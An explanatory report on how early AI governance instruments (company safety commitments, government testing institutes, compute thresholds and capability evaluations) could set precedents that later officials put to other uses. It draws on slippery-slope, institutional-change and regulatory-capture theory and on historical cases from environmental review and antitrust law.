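# Unintended Precedent Effects of Early AI Governance Instruments

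## The four instruments and what they were built to do

Between 2023 and 2025, governments, companies and researchers built the first instruments designed specifically to govern the most capable AI systems. Companies published safety promises, the UK and US governments opened institutes to test new models, officials and lawmakers tied legal duties to the amount of computing used to train a model, and researchers developed tests for dangerous abilities. All four were meant to reduce the risks of AI. By late 2026, government officials had used these instruments, or powers close to them, to threaten developers, withhold findings and control who may use a model. One explanation is a *precedent effect*, in which an earlier rule, body or practice makes a later, different use of power easier, whether through law, through staff and data, or through what people accept as normal. The rival explanation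 is that officials already had the power and would have used it even without these instruments. Telling the two apart requires knowing what each instrument was at its start and how much legal force it had.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, though each law defines the term differently. Developers train such a model by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations over text and other data. The total number of operations is the model's training compute, measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single operation on decimal numbers. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. A statute is a law that a legislature passes, and it normally stands until the legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down. An executive order is an instruction from the US president to federal agencies. It must rest on power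 that the Constitution or a statute already gives the president, and the next president can revoke it immediately.

### Voluntary commitments

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires a company to make. In mid-2023, the US had no law written for frontier models, and companies were about to release more powerful ones. On 21 July, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to a common list of promises, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023).

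The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight promises by AI companies. The companies would attack their own models before major releases to find weaknesses, a practice called red-teaming, with particular attention to help with weapons, hacking, and whether a model could copy itself. They would share information about dangers with one another and with governments, reward outsiders who reported flaws, and protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. They would also mark AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on each major model's abilities and limits, study harms such as bias and loss of privacy, and build AI for problems like cancer and climate change. Promises about particular models covered only generative models more powerful overall than those already released, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2.

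Eight more companies joined on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the White House called the promises an "important bridge to government action".

No agency could order a company to keep these promises. Breaking one carried some legal risk, because the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, can pursue a company that deceives the public. But that authority is not a power to demand a test. The companies intended the promises to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", so they had no end date if Congress passed nothing.

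The second set came from the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, where the British and South Korean governments announced sixteen signatories. They included most of the 2023 group, along with Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Zhipu.ai from China, and xAI. In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to name thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

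This went further than the White House list, which contained no promise to stop. But each company set its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them. Companies would take input on the thresholds from their home governments "as appropriate", and would share details too sensitive to publish with trusted actors, including those governments. The signatories did not agree on any rules for what governments could do with this information.

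Compliance was mixed. Three of the four developers that had agreed in November 2023 to let the British government test models before release had not done so by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). Developers did better on the promise to publish. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written from the Paris summit in February 2025, lists new or updated frameworks from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42.

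### Safety institutes

A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models. The British one grew out of a task force and was named the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Its founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), said existing testing fell short because most tests of the strongest models took place inside the companies that made them, and nobody outside could verify the results. Ministers added that only governments could test for national security dangers, because such tests draw on very sensitive knowledge.

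The paper gave the institute three jobs: evaluating models, doing basic safety research, and voluntarily passing information between companies, governments and the public. Its evaluations would cover misuse by criminals and weapon-makers, harms to society such as biased outputs, the strength of a model's safeguards, and loss of human control. Ministers also made clear that the institute was "not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe, and would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions".

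On 1 November 2023, the US Department of Commerce announced that it would establish an American counterpart within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency that develops measurements and technical standards. The announcement, *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), listed the institute's tasks as developing testing standards, finding ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and providing places where researchers could test models. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, said at the think tank CSIS that "we're not a regulatory organization" because frontier models were so new that her staff had to be nimble (*The U.S. Vision for AI Safety*, 2024).

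Access to models therefore depended on agreement. On 29 August 2024, NIST announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* that Anthropic and OpenAI would give the institute access to major new models before and after release, and that the institute would suggest safety improvements in return. These agreements were memoranda of understanding, which are not legally binding, as Jackson noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024), so either company could have stopped cooperating without breaking any rule. From the first test onward, the institutes did accumulate expert staff and working relations with the companies, which would remain even if a minister or secretary gave the institute a different mission.

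### Compute thresholds

A government that wants to regulate dangerous models has to specify which ones, preferably before anyone has built them. A compute threshold does this by applying legal duties to any model whose training compute exceeds a set amount. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, gives the reasoning. More training compute tends to produce a more capable model. Developers can estimate the amount before training starts, and outsiders can check it afterwards. Because the largest training runs cost millions of dollars, a high threshold exempts universities and small firms.

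President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, set the first compute threshold to take effect. It directed the Commerce Department to require reports from anyone developing a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences (Federal Register, 2023). Developers had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of red-team tests. Owners of computing clusters that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second also had to report. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would take about eleven and a half days to reach 10^26 operations. The thresholds were interim, and the Commerce Department was to replace them and keep the new ones up to date.

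The order had more legal force than any company promise because it rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute about directing industry for national defense. But it only required developers above the threshold to report information, and they could train and release any model as long as they did.

The EU acted through legislation. According to the European Commission's summary, *Article 51*, the AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model on other criteria, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The resulting duties go beyond reporting, since a provider must evaluate the model, test it against attack, and assess and reduce the risks, as well as report serious incidents. The classification rule took effect on 2 August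 2025, according to the annotated text of *Article 51* at artificialintelligenceact.eu.

The European compute threshold is ten times lower than the American one. The real gap is somewhat wider, because the EU total includes later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, while estimates of training compute usually cover only the final main training run. The law journal article reports that training compute for frontier models grew by a factor of four to five a year up to May 2024. At that rate, a tenfold gap amounted to roughly eighteen months of growth in training compute.

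Supporters of thresholds knew the numbers would become outdated. The same article cites research finding that improvements in algorithms are equivalent to doubling compute every nine months. If that pace held for three years, a developer could match an older model with a sixteenth of the operations. The article concludes that a threshold should be a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, with a procedure for updating it. European lawmakers took a similar approach in recital 111 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. They described the threshold as "initial", to be adjusted over time and used alongside direct measures of capability.

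*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) warned early on that regulating compute could threaten privacy and centralize power, and it recommended procedural safeguards on every control. It argued that compute is well suited to government regulation because governments can detect it, measure it and deny it to particular users. These properties also make compute easy to regulate for purposes other than safety.

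### Evaluations for dangerous capabilities

Evaluations try to measure a model's danger directly rather than using compute as a proxy. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), published in May by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research centres, argued for such evaluations. It distinguished tests of whether a model *could* do serious harm, for example through hacking or manipulation, from tests of whether it would be inclined to, and proposed that the results inform decisions about training, release and security. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), published in July, acknowledged that the methods were "in the early stages of development".

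A 2024 primer by the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, shows how undeveloped AI evaluation still was. The ideal test of whether a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon would give novices the model and a laboratory and count how many succeeded, but nobody could responsibly run it. Researchers can substitute a harmless organism and set laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, but that is slow and expensive. Most evaluations at the time were much simpler, often questions about biology or chemistry that are easier than the real task. A model that fails them is probably not dangerous, but one that passes may or may not be. Results can also understate a model's ability if testers don't draw it out fully, or overstate it if the model has memorised similar questions.

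An evaluation has no legal force of its own, but the other three instruments all rely on it. Companies staked their reputations on red-teaming by promising to do it, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report the results, and the EU made testing compulsory for models above its compute threshold. The purpose of a test therefore depends on who orders it and what happens after a bad result.

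### Practice first, law later

Outside the EU, the makers of these instruments chose them over legislation mostly because they were quick and because nobody yet knew what a good law would contain. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* connected the institutes to the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to steer before its effects are known and hard to change by the time people understand them. A testing body was a way to learn about those effects sooner. Voluntary rules also let people cooperate who disagreed about the danger. The Carnegie primer argued that a promise to add safeguards only if a model shows a certain ability gives protection to those who expect the ability soon and requires little beyond testing from those who doubt it will ever come.

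Almost everyone involved expected law to follow. The White House called its commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations. Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS wrote in its commentary on the announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), that the step "must lead towards future binding regulations". Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) that the promises made at Seoul helped "lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation".

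Wildeford compares the companies' promises to aviation safety standards, which airlines adopted through their own associations and regulators later wrote into law. He also gives reasons to doubt the comparison. Aviation had decades, a company can drop a promise under competitive pressure, and each company gains if it cuts corners while its rivals do not. He worries that the law will come too late. Officials could also take up the practice before any legislature has defined its purpose, and the founding texts offered little protection against that. The order, the US institute and the promises all left most of the later choices to whoever held executive office.

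The main dates up to late 2026 are these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | Researchers publish the case for dangerous-capability evaluations |
| July and September 2023 | Fifteen companies make the White House commitments |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 |
| November 2023 | The UK and US governments announce their safety institutes |
| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies make the Seoul commitments |
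| 13 June 2024 | The EU adopts the AI Act |
| 29 August 2024 | Anthropic and OpenAI agree to testing by the US institute |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 |
| February 2025 | Companies publish safety frameworks around the Paris summit; the UK body becomes the AI Security Institute |
| June 2025 | The US institute becomes CAISI |
| 2 August 2025 | The EU's 10^25 FLOP rule takes effect |
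| 2026 | The US institute becomes CAISSI; Executive Order 14409 has agencies designate "covered frontier models" by a classified test of hacking ability |

### Three senses of precedent

The word "precedent" has three senses, which differ a good deal in strength. In the strict sense, it means a court decision that later courts must follow. None of the founding texts was a precedent in this sense, because companies, officials and lawmakers, rather than judges, wrote them.

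"Precedent" can also mean an agency's reading of a statute. When the Commerce Department treated the Defense Production Act as authority to demand reports from AI developers, it recorded one view of how far that 1950 law reaches. A court could reject that view, and a later administration could abandon it. But revoking the executive order did not erase it, and government lawyers who want to stretch the statute again can cite the earlier use.

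The third kind of precedent is expectation. Once several companies have given a government their models to test before release, a company that declines is expected to explain why. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, used the word in roughly this sense when he said the Seoul commitments set "a precedent for global standards on AI safety". Expectation is the weakest of the three in law, but it can take hold without a judge or lawyer. It can also acquire legal weight. Courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what comparable companies do, as Wildeford points out, so a practice that began as a voluntary promise can become the standard a judge applies.

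## How an instrument comes to serve a different aim

An early choice can shape a later one, as when a judge adopts a company's promise as the standard of care. Lawyers, economists and political scientists have described several other ways this can happen, most of them before anyone was trying to govern AI. Their theories differ over who turns an instrument to a new aim and whether that person could have achieved the aim without it.

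### Precedent as a constraint

In ordinary life, having decided one way in the past gives a person no general reason to decide that way again, unless somebody has relied on the earlier decision or come to expect the same treatment, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* observes. But a judge under a rule of precedent must follow an earlier decision even if she disagrees with it, at least when the two cases plainly raise the same question, as *Why Precedent in Law (and Elsewhere) is Not Totally (or Even Substantially) About Analogy* (Schauer, 2007) explains. The paper contrasts this with argument by analogy, in which a person picks a helpful earlier case. Because precedent takes away the later judge's choice, the old result may be repeated in circumstances the first judge never considered.

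The early AI instruments do not bind anyone in this way, so a president who cited Executive Order 14110 to support a harsher order would be arguing by analogy. The exception for reliance and expectation matters more, because if a government has tested every major model for several years, the public may come to count on those tests, and a later government would find it awkward to stop.

### Slippery slopes

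In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, Volokh (2003) defines a slippery slope as any situation in which decision A, which a person might like, materially raises the probability that others will make decision B, which that person opposes. This can happen even when A does not logically imply B and a clear line separates them, because other people may not choose to stop at that line.

Volokh's simplest mechanism is cost. In his hypothetical, a city considers putting video cameras on its street lamps. 20% of voters oppose any filming, 20% want cameras but no archive and no face recognition, and 60% want the full system. In each of the two groups that want cameras, 30% think they cost too much. The full system would therefore get 42% of the vote and fail, while the limited system would get 56% and pass if a change in the law needs 55%. Once the city has paid for the cameras, the objection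 about cost disappears and the full system wins with 60%. Nobody has changed their mind about privacy, but the people who wanted only limited filming have helped bring about the result they liked least.

Volokh lists four things a government can gain from a first decision that make a later one easier: information, tools, experience and legal power. For example, a duty to report large training runs gives officials a list of the companies they could later send orders to.

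A weak rule can also create demand for a stronger one. Some people would prefer no rule but dislike an unenforced rule even more, so they support tough enforcement once the rule exists. If AI companies openly broke a promise to let a government test their models, people who had never wanted compulsory testing might come to support it. A rule that is hard to administer can lead to a stricter one too. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes* points out that a nuanced rule is hard to sustain because it takes effort to apply and invites error. An agency that struggled to judge which models were dangerous might require approval for all of them.

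Other slippery slopes work by changing people's attitudes. Most voters have no time to investigate each policy, so they may treat a law's existence as evidence that its reasoning is sound. Volokh conjectures that this effect is strongest on complex subjects where few people have firm views. AI policy fits that description. People may also forget why a law exists. A camera that photographs drivers who run red lights could persuade them that the police may film traffic offenders or, more broadly, that the government may film everyone in public. Similarly, years of testing whether models help with biological weapons might persuade people that governments may check models for mass-casualty risks or, more broadly, that governments may decide what models are allowed to say.

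Volokh also describes political momentum, in which one victory makes a movement look strong enough to win the next, so legislators become reluctant to oppose it. But he writes mainly about voters, legislators and judges, and says he did not look closely at executive decisions. Most of the American AI instruments came from the executive branch. A cabinet secretary can use an agency's staff for something new without winning a vote, so shifting coalitions probably matter less in these cases than the information and staff the secretary already has.

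### Conversion, layering and drift

Political scientists who study institutions look at what happens to rules after they are written. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, examined American social programmes since the 1970s. Most had survived attempts to cut them but covered a shrinking share of the risks people faced. Hacker's explanation is that opponents of a popular programme often leave its text alone and instead change how administrators run it, block updates to it, or build something new on top of it. Streeck and Thelen, in *Introduction* (2005), complained that scholars tended to dismiss such changes as minor adjustments by stable systems.

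Mahoney and Thelen (2010), in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, classify such changes by what happens to the old rule. If someone removes it and puts another in its place, they call the change displacement. In the other three types, the old rule survives:

| Type | What goes in | What changes | What comes out | A possible AI case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion | An existing rule or body | Officials interpret or apply it differently | A new aim in much the same form | A minister tells a safety institute's testers to look for political bias instead of weapons risks |
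| Layering | An existing rule or body | Lawmakers add new rules beside it | A combined system that works differently from the original | A legislature makes a voluntary test a condition of selling to the government |
| Drift | An existing rule | Circumstances change and nobody updates the rule | The same text with a different effect | A fixed compute threshold covers more ordinary models every year |

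Conversion is possible because no rule can anticipate every situation and the people who apply a rule are often not the people who wrote it. Mahoney and Thelen expect change to begin in the gap between a rule and its enforcement. They cite the US commission that handles job discrimination, which Congress deliberately made weak in 1964. Its officials worked with civil rights groups to bring cases, and courts read the law broadly, which produced one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world. "Conversion" is a neutral term for this change, which people may see as a success or an abuse depending on their view of affirmative action.

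A feature can take on a new function even if nobody reinterprets it. President Franklin Roosevelt chose to fund Social Security, the US public pension system, from workers' contributions because he wanted to stop populists from expanding it recklessly. Decades later, the same feature protected the system from conservatives who wanted to shrink it. The system's designers could not foresee who would benefit from its financing rules, and the designers of AI instruments are unlikely to do better because the technology changes so fast.

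### Capture, and coalitions with mixed motives

The economist George Stigler doubted that regulation usually starts out serving the public. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that industries generally acquire their regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. The state can coerce people, which no private firm can lawfully do. An industry can use that power to obtain subsidies, keep out new rivals, hold back substitute products or fix prices. Stigler expected industries to prefer barriers against rivals over cash subsidies, because newcomers would claim a share of the cash. His example was the American quota on imported oil, which cost consumers about $5 billion in higher prices, although $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry.

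Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that 48 states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways wanted to hold back a new competitor. Limits were looser in states where farmers owned many trucks, where rail journeys were longer and trucks therefore competed less with trains, and where the roads were better. These factors explained about half the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The pattern fits the theory, though a regulator who cared only about the public would also allow heavier trucks on better roads.

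Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture", although scholars now associate it with his article. A reassessment in ProMarket, fifty years after publication, lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) summarizes the economist Sam Peltzman's more moderate position. A rule can improve health or safety on balance and still favour large firms. Established drug companies can afford to prove that a new medicine is safe and effective much more easily than small ones, and the costs of the 2010 Dodd-Frank banking reforms led many small banks to leave the market.

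On this account, a protective rule raises the cost of entering the market and leaves incumbents with fewer rivals. A compulsory test that cost every AI developer the same amount would hardly affect a large company but could stop a start-up. That would be a side effect unless the large companies shaped the test to produce it, in which case it would be capture. Stigler also recognized the opposite danger, that the state might single out an industry "to be used for alien purposes". Officials who gain power over AI developers can use it to harm them as well as to help them.

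When Bruce Yandle joined a US government council on wages and prices in 1976, he expected to teach regulators some economics, but many already knew it. He was more surprised that some industry representatives feared he would succeed in removing costly rules. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explained their reaction by comparing it to support for laws that closed bars on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for the laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because closing the bars removed legal competition. Regulators were content because the laws were easy to administer.

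In AI governance, safety campaigners might support a licence for frontier models to prevent accidents, while large developers support it to keep out rivals. Nobody would have to convert the rule to a different use, because it would serve both aims from the start. The larger coalition would make it easier to pass and, because both groups would defend it, harder to reform.

In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle later described his theory as "perhaps novel but crude". Dudley (2018) refined it in *Bootleggers & Baptists*, drawing on her experience of government. She found such coalitions everywhere, but the moral arguments that prevailed varied greatly between administrations. A rule can therefore outlast its original justification. For example, companies that profit from an AI licence could defend it on safety grounds under one president and national security grounds under another.

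### Procedure as political control

Legislators cannot watch an agency every day, and they may lose the next election. In 1987, McCubbins, Noll and Weingast argued that legislators address these problems partly through procedure. A law can specify whom an agency must notify, whose comments it must consider and what evidence it must produce. Such requirements slow the agency down and warn chosen groups before it acts. They also give some groups influence over the agency, which keeps its decisions closer to the original bargain and favours the coalition that passed the law, even after its members have left office. If a safety institute had to consult developers, and nobody else, before publishing its test results, it would probably publish fewer results that developers disliked.

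If the deck-stacking theory is right, procedure can protect an instrument from conversion. But a procedure remains open to whoever is best at using it. Balla (1998), in *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, studied public comments on a reform of how Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, pays doctors. Contrary to the theory's prediction, the agency responded more to doctors who expected lower fees than to the reform's intended beneficiaries. Balla adds that Congress may still have influenced the agency in other ways. This is only one case, but it shows that a right to comment may help the people who were supposed to lose money under a law.

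### Four questions for each case

These theories overlap, and one event can fit several of them. A government that puts a safety institute to a new use may be converting it, taking advantage of lower costs and pleasing large companies all at once. Four questions help to separate what happened from the label:

1. What did the later actor reuse? It might be legal authority, staff, data or an accepted practice. If the answer is none of these, the earlier instrument is only a resemblance.
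2. Would the actor have had the power anyway? An older statute may have allowed the same step, or the actor may have been able to hire the same experts within weeks.
3. Did the new use defeat the original aim, or serve it by harsher means? Using a safety test to punish a political opponent defeats the aim. Making a voluntary safety test compulsory may serve it, even if the companies that volunteered feel cheated.
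4. Did the design make the turn easier? Vague purposes, wide discretion and the absence of an expiry date all leave room for reinterpretation.

An old instrument can have a real connection to a new use yet make little difference to the outcome. For example, a minister might reuse an institute's staff for a task that another agency could have done just as well.

### A worked example with invented numbers

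The question of whether the power existed anyway carries more weight than the other three, and a simple model shows why. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose a government is deciding whether to create a body that tests AI models. People who share the founders' aim will control the body for a share *p* of the time, and under them it yields a benefit *b*. Other people will be in power for the remaining share, 1 − *p*, and they will do harm *c*. Some of that harm would occur even without the testing body, because they would use other powers. Let *k* be the share of the harm that depends on the body. Compared with not creating it, the body is worth

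value = *pb* − (1 − *p*)*kc*

If *p* = 0.5, *b* = 1 and *c* = 2, the expected benefit is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and the expected harm due to the body is 0.5 × *k* × 2 = *k*, so the body's value is 0.5 − *k*. That value is +0.3 if a fifth of the harm depends on the body (*k* = 0.2), zero if half does (*k* = 0.5), and −0.5 if all of it does (*k* = 1).

One can think of *k* as the share of the expected harm that the testing body accounts for. Suppose a hostile official would certainly carry out a harmful plan if the body existed, and would have an 80% chance of carrying it out without the body. The body then accounts for a fifth of the expected harm, so *k* is 0.2. If the chance without the body were zero, *k* would be 1.

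In general, the break-even point is *k* = *pb* / ((1 − *p*)*c*). If people who share the founders' aim held power two-thirds of the time, the break-even point would rise to 1, and the body could never do more harm than good. If the potential harm were 10 instead of 2, with power evenly split, the break-even point would fall to 0.1. Even a small contribution to a very large harm would then be enough to outweigh the good the body does.

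Where parties alternate in power, nobody can plausibly claim that *p* will stay close to 1 for decades, but people do disagree about *b* and *k*. Someone who believes that testing will prevent a catastrophe will set *b* so high that *k* hardly matters. Two people can also agree that testing is useful and that its misuse would be serious, yet reach opposite conclusions about whether to build the body because they disagree about *k*. The defender assumes that a determined official would have found some other statute, while the critic assumes that the official would have failed without the body's staff and data.

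How much an earlier instrument contributed to a later measure is the hardest thing to measure, because it depends on what would have happened without the instrument. Volokh acknowledges that it is often hard to tell whether an earlier decision caused a later one or the later one would have happened even if the earlier one had been blocked. The best evidence is indirect, such as the text of older statutes, earlier uses of the same power, and the time and money needed to replace what the instrument supplied. Statements by the people involved are weaker evidence, because an official defending a new measure in court has a reason to say that the power is old, and so do the people who drafted the instrument the official used.

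The formula assumes that the whole benefit depends on the testing body, but if hostile officials could have managed without it, perhaps friendly officials could have too. Defenders of an instrument tend to overlook this. If the share *k* applies equally to benefit and harm, the value becomes *k*(*pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*), which is −0.5*k* with the numbers above, so the body does net harm at any *k* above zero. "They had the power anyway" is therefore a good defence only if the instrument adds more to good uses than to bad ones. That may well be true of testing, because finding out whether a model could help make a biological weapon takes expert staff, while threatening a company may take only a letter and an old statute.

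### Two objections

Many people distrust slippery slope arguments because almost any law could lead to a worse one, and a government that took every such risk seriously would never act. Volokh agrees that the risk cannot always be decisive, and that some first steps are worth taking despite it. Rizzo and Whitman (2003), in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, likewise claim only that one step makes the next more likely, not inevitable. To make a useful argument of this kind, one has to identify who would behave differently after the first step, and why. Volokh thinks slippery slopes are unlikely where voters are well informed, hold firm views and prefer a compromise to either extreme.

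Some critics say that a society able to stop now will be able to stop later. Volokh answers that a later majority may still be able to stop but no longer want to, as with the voters who objected to face recognition only because of the price of the cameras. He also reports a more awkward criticism from a scholar named Enoch, that people are so bad at telling sound slippery-slope arguments from unsound ones that they should reject them all. Volokh disagrees but provides no data on how well people tell the two apart. Asking for an estimate of *k* at least makes an argument easier to challenge, because whoever makes the argument has to say what the later official would have lacked.

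A measure that most people consider worthwhile can also fail because a few swing voters worry about what will follow. Volokh calls this problem the slippery slope inefficiency.

The other objection is that declining to act also sets a precedent. People who treat existing law as a guide to what is right may also take the absence of a law as a sign that none is needed. Hacker's work on drift shows that blocking a change can alter what a policy does as much as passing one. Volokh notes that defeating a modest measure can make a drastic one more likely if it angers a public that wants action. In the model, *k* would then be negative. The testing body would reduce the harm done by hostile officials, and it would be worth building on both counts.

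This objection is right that there is no neutral starting point. A proposal has to be compared with what would probably happen without it, which may be a hurried response to an accident under whatever statute is available. But while inaction leaves habits and expectations, a new instrument can also leave trained staff, confidential data and a legal argument, all of which a later official can use immediately.

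## Earlier laws and procedures that were turned

Old cases with open records make it easier to judge whether officials would have managed without an earlier instrument. The five below come from environmental, antitrust, emergency and export law and from US Senate procedure. They were chosen because the law or procedure was turned, and laws that work as intended for decades attract much less attention, so these cases can show how a turn happens but not how often.

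### Environmental review

President Nixon signed the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) on 1 January 1970. It requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a project before they build, fund or permit it. If the effects may be significant, the agency must write a full environmental impact statement, publish a draft and respond to public comments. The agency does not have to choose the least harmful option. The California Environmental Quality Act, passed the same year, also requires state and local agencies to reduce significant harm where feasible. In 1972 the state's supreme court applied it to private projects that need a government permit, including a great deal of new housing.

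NEPA's text contains no right to sue, but courts allowed suits under a general statute on agency procedure, and from 1971 they strictly enforced the duty to study environmental effects. Judges examine the study closely but mostly leave the decision itself to the agency. An opponent who could never persuade a judge that a wind farm is a bad idea can still argue that the agency failed to study its effect on a particular bat species. If the opponent wins, the agency has to do the missing study, and even a losing case may delay the project by a year or two.

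Agencies therefore write defensively. *High litigation rates for energy projects* (2023), a post of extracts from research by Bennon and Wilson, calls this "litigation proofing". Opponents with the money and motivation to sue add more to a review's length than the environmental impacts do. Contentious studies run to thousands of pages, although federal guidance has recommended page limits since 1978.

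Clean energy developers often face these lawsuits. *Taking Green Energy Projects to Court*, from the research institute Resources for the Future, found that opponents sued nearly a third of the solar projects and half of the wind projects that had completed a full impact statement. Agencies and developers usually won, but most cases went to appeal. Lighter reviews can also be slow. According to the institute's *Delays to Wind and Solar Energy Projects*, 13 of 19 solar projects that had only a shorter assessment exceeded the one-year limit Congress set in 2023.

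The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that wants faster permits, looked at projects of all kinds. Its 2024 study, *Understanding NEPA Litigation*, counted 387 appeals between 2013 and 2022 and concluded that the lawsuits work overwhelmingly as a form of delay. Agencies won about 80% of the appeals, according to a summary by the National Association of Manufacturers, an industry lobby. The institute's follow-up, *The Procedural Hangover*, covered more than 1,400 cases in trial and appeals courts. The median infrastructure project in these cases spent 19 months in litigation.

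NEPA's defenders think such figures exaggerate the problem. The law blog Legal Planet objected that the first study counted only appeals, although many suits end in the trial court. In *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA’s Impact* (2025), the same blog found the second study better and more open about its limits, but complained that its recommendations did not account for them. *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* (Ruple and Race, 2020) reviewed 1,499 cases from thirteen years and found that only one NEPA decision in 450 went to court, and that the rate was falling.

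Much of this disagreement comes from which decisions are counted. Ruple and Race's data include about 115 cases a year, so a rate of one case per 450 decisions implies about 52,000 decisions a year. Agencies complete only hundreds of full impact statements annually, and most of the other decisions concern smaller matters that few people would pay a lawyer to fight. The chance that a large wind farm will be challenged in court is closer to one in two.

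In 2025 federal appeals courts decided 32 NEPA cases and agencies lost only three outright, according to the National Association of Environmental Professionals. Critics can cite this record as evidence that the lawsuits achieved little except delay, but defenders can argue that agencies won because the threat of a lawsuit had made them do the study properly.

In California, the main complaint about environmental review concerns housing. Neighbours of the University of California at Berkeley sued over a plan for student housing, and in 2023 an appeals court agreed that the university should have studied noise from the students. The legislature responded by removing residents' noise from the review, and the state's supreme court ruled for the university in 2024. In June 2025 California exempted most new housing in built-up areas from review.

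Federal reform came in the same period. *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)*, by the Congressional Research Service, records that Congress amended the act in 2023 and 2025 and that the White House withdrew its government-wide NEPA rules in 2025. The 2025 amendment lets developers pay for a faster review. In a 2025 case about a railway for carrying crude oil out of Utah, the Supreme Court also told judges to defer more to agencies about what an environmental study must cover. Changes that speed up wind farms also speed up oil projects, so environmental groups lose some of the protection they gained in 1970.

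Opponents of wind farms used the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) against them without any change to the law. They relied on agencies' duty to study environmental effects and on the courts' willingness to enforce it. This was easy because there is always another effect that an agency could have studied. NEPA accounts for only part of the delay, since opponents could also use zoning and wildlife law, and renewable projects face obstacles besides permits and lawsuits. Some suits also serve the law's original aim, because a solar farm can destroy desert habitat.

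### The Sherman Act and the hatters

Congress passed the Sherman Act in 1890 to control the trusts, the large combinations that dominated industries such as oil and sugar. It banned "every" contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of interstate trade, and let anyone harmed by one sue for three times the damage. In 1893 a federal court in Louisiana granted the government an order under the act against a combination of labour unions. Two years later the Supreme Court refused to apply the act to the company that controlled nearly all American sugar refining.

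The best-known labour case came from hat-making. According to the manufacturer's complaint, the United Hatters of North America had got 70 of the country's 82 fur-hat makers to accept its terms. Dietrich Loewe, who had a factory in Danbury, Connecticut, refused. His workers went on strike in 1902, and the union and the American Federation of Labor organized a boycott of his hats and of the shops that sold them, as far away as San Francisco. Loewe sued the federation, the local union's officers and 250 residents of Danbury and Norwalk who belonged to the hatters' organizations (Connecticut Judicial Branch, *Tapping the Scales of Justice*).

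A trial judge dismissed the suit in 1906, but the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *Loewe v. Lawlor* (1908). Chief Justice Fuller pointed to the word "every" and noted that Congress had considered but did not adopt several proposals to exempt organizations of farmers and workers. The hatters lost at trial, and after an appeal and a second trial in 1912 they owed $250,000, according to DocsTeach's *Writ Filed in the Case of Loewe v. Lawlor*. Because the union was not a corporation, individual hatters were liable, and some nearly lost their homes.

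The campaign for the act was directed against the trusts, but the act used a word broad enough to cover every trust, and that word also covered a boycott by hatters. Fuller would have denied that anyone had turned the law, since Congress could have exempted unions and did not, which is a fair point about the text.

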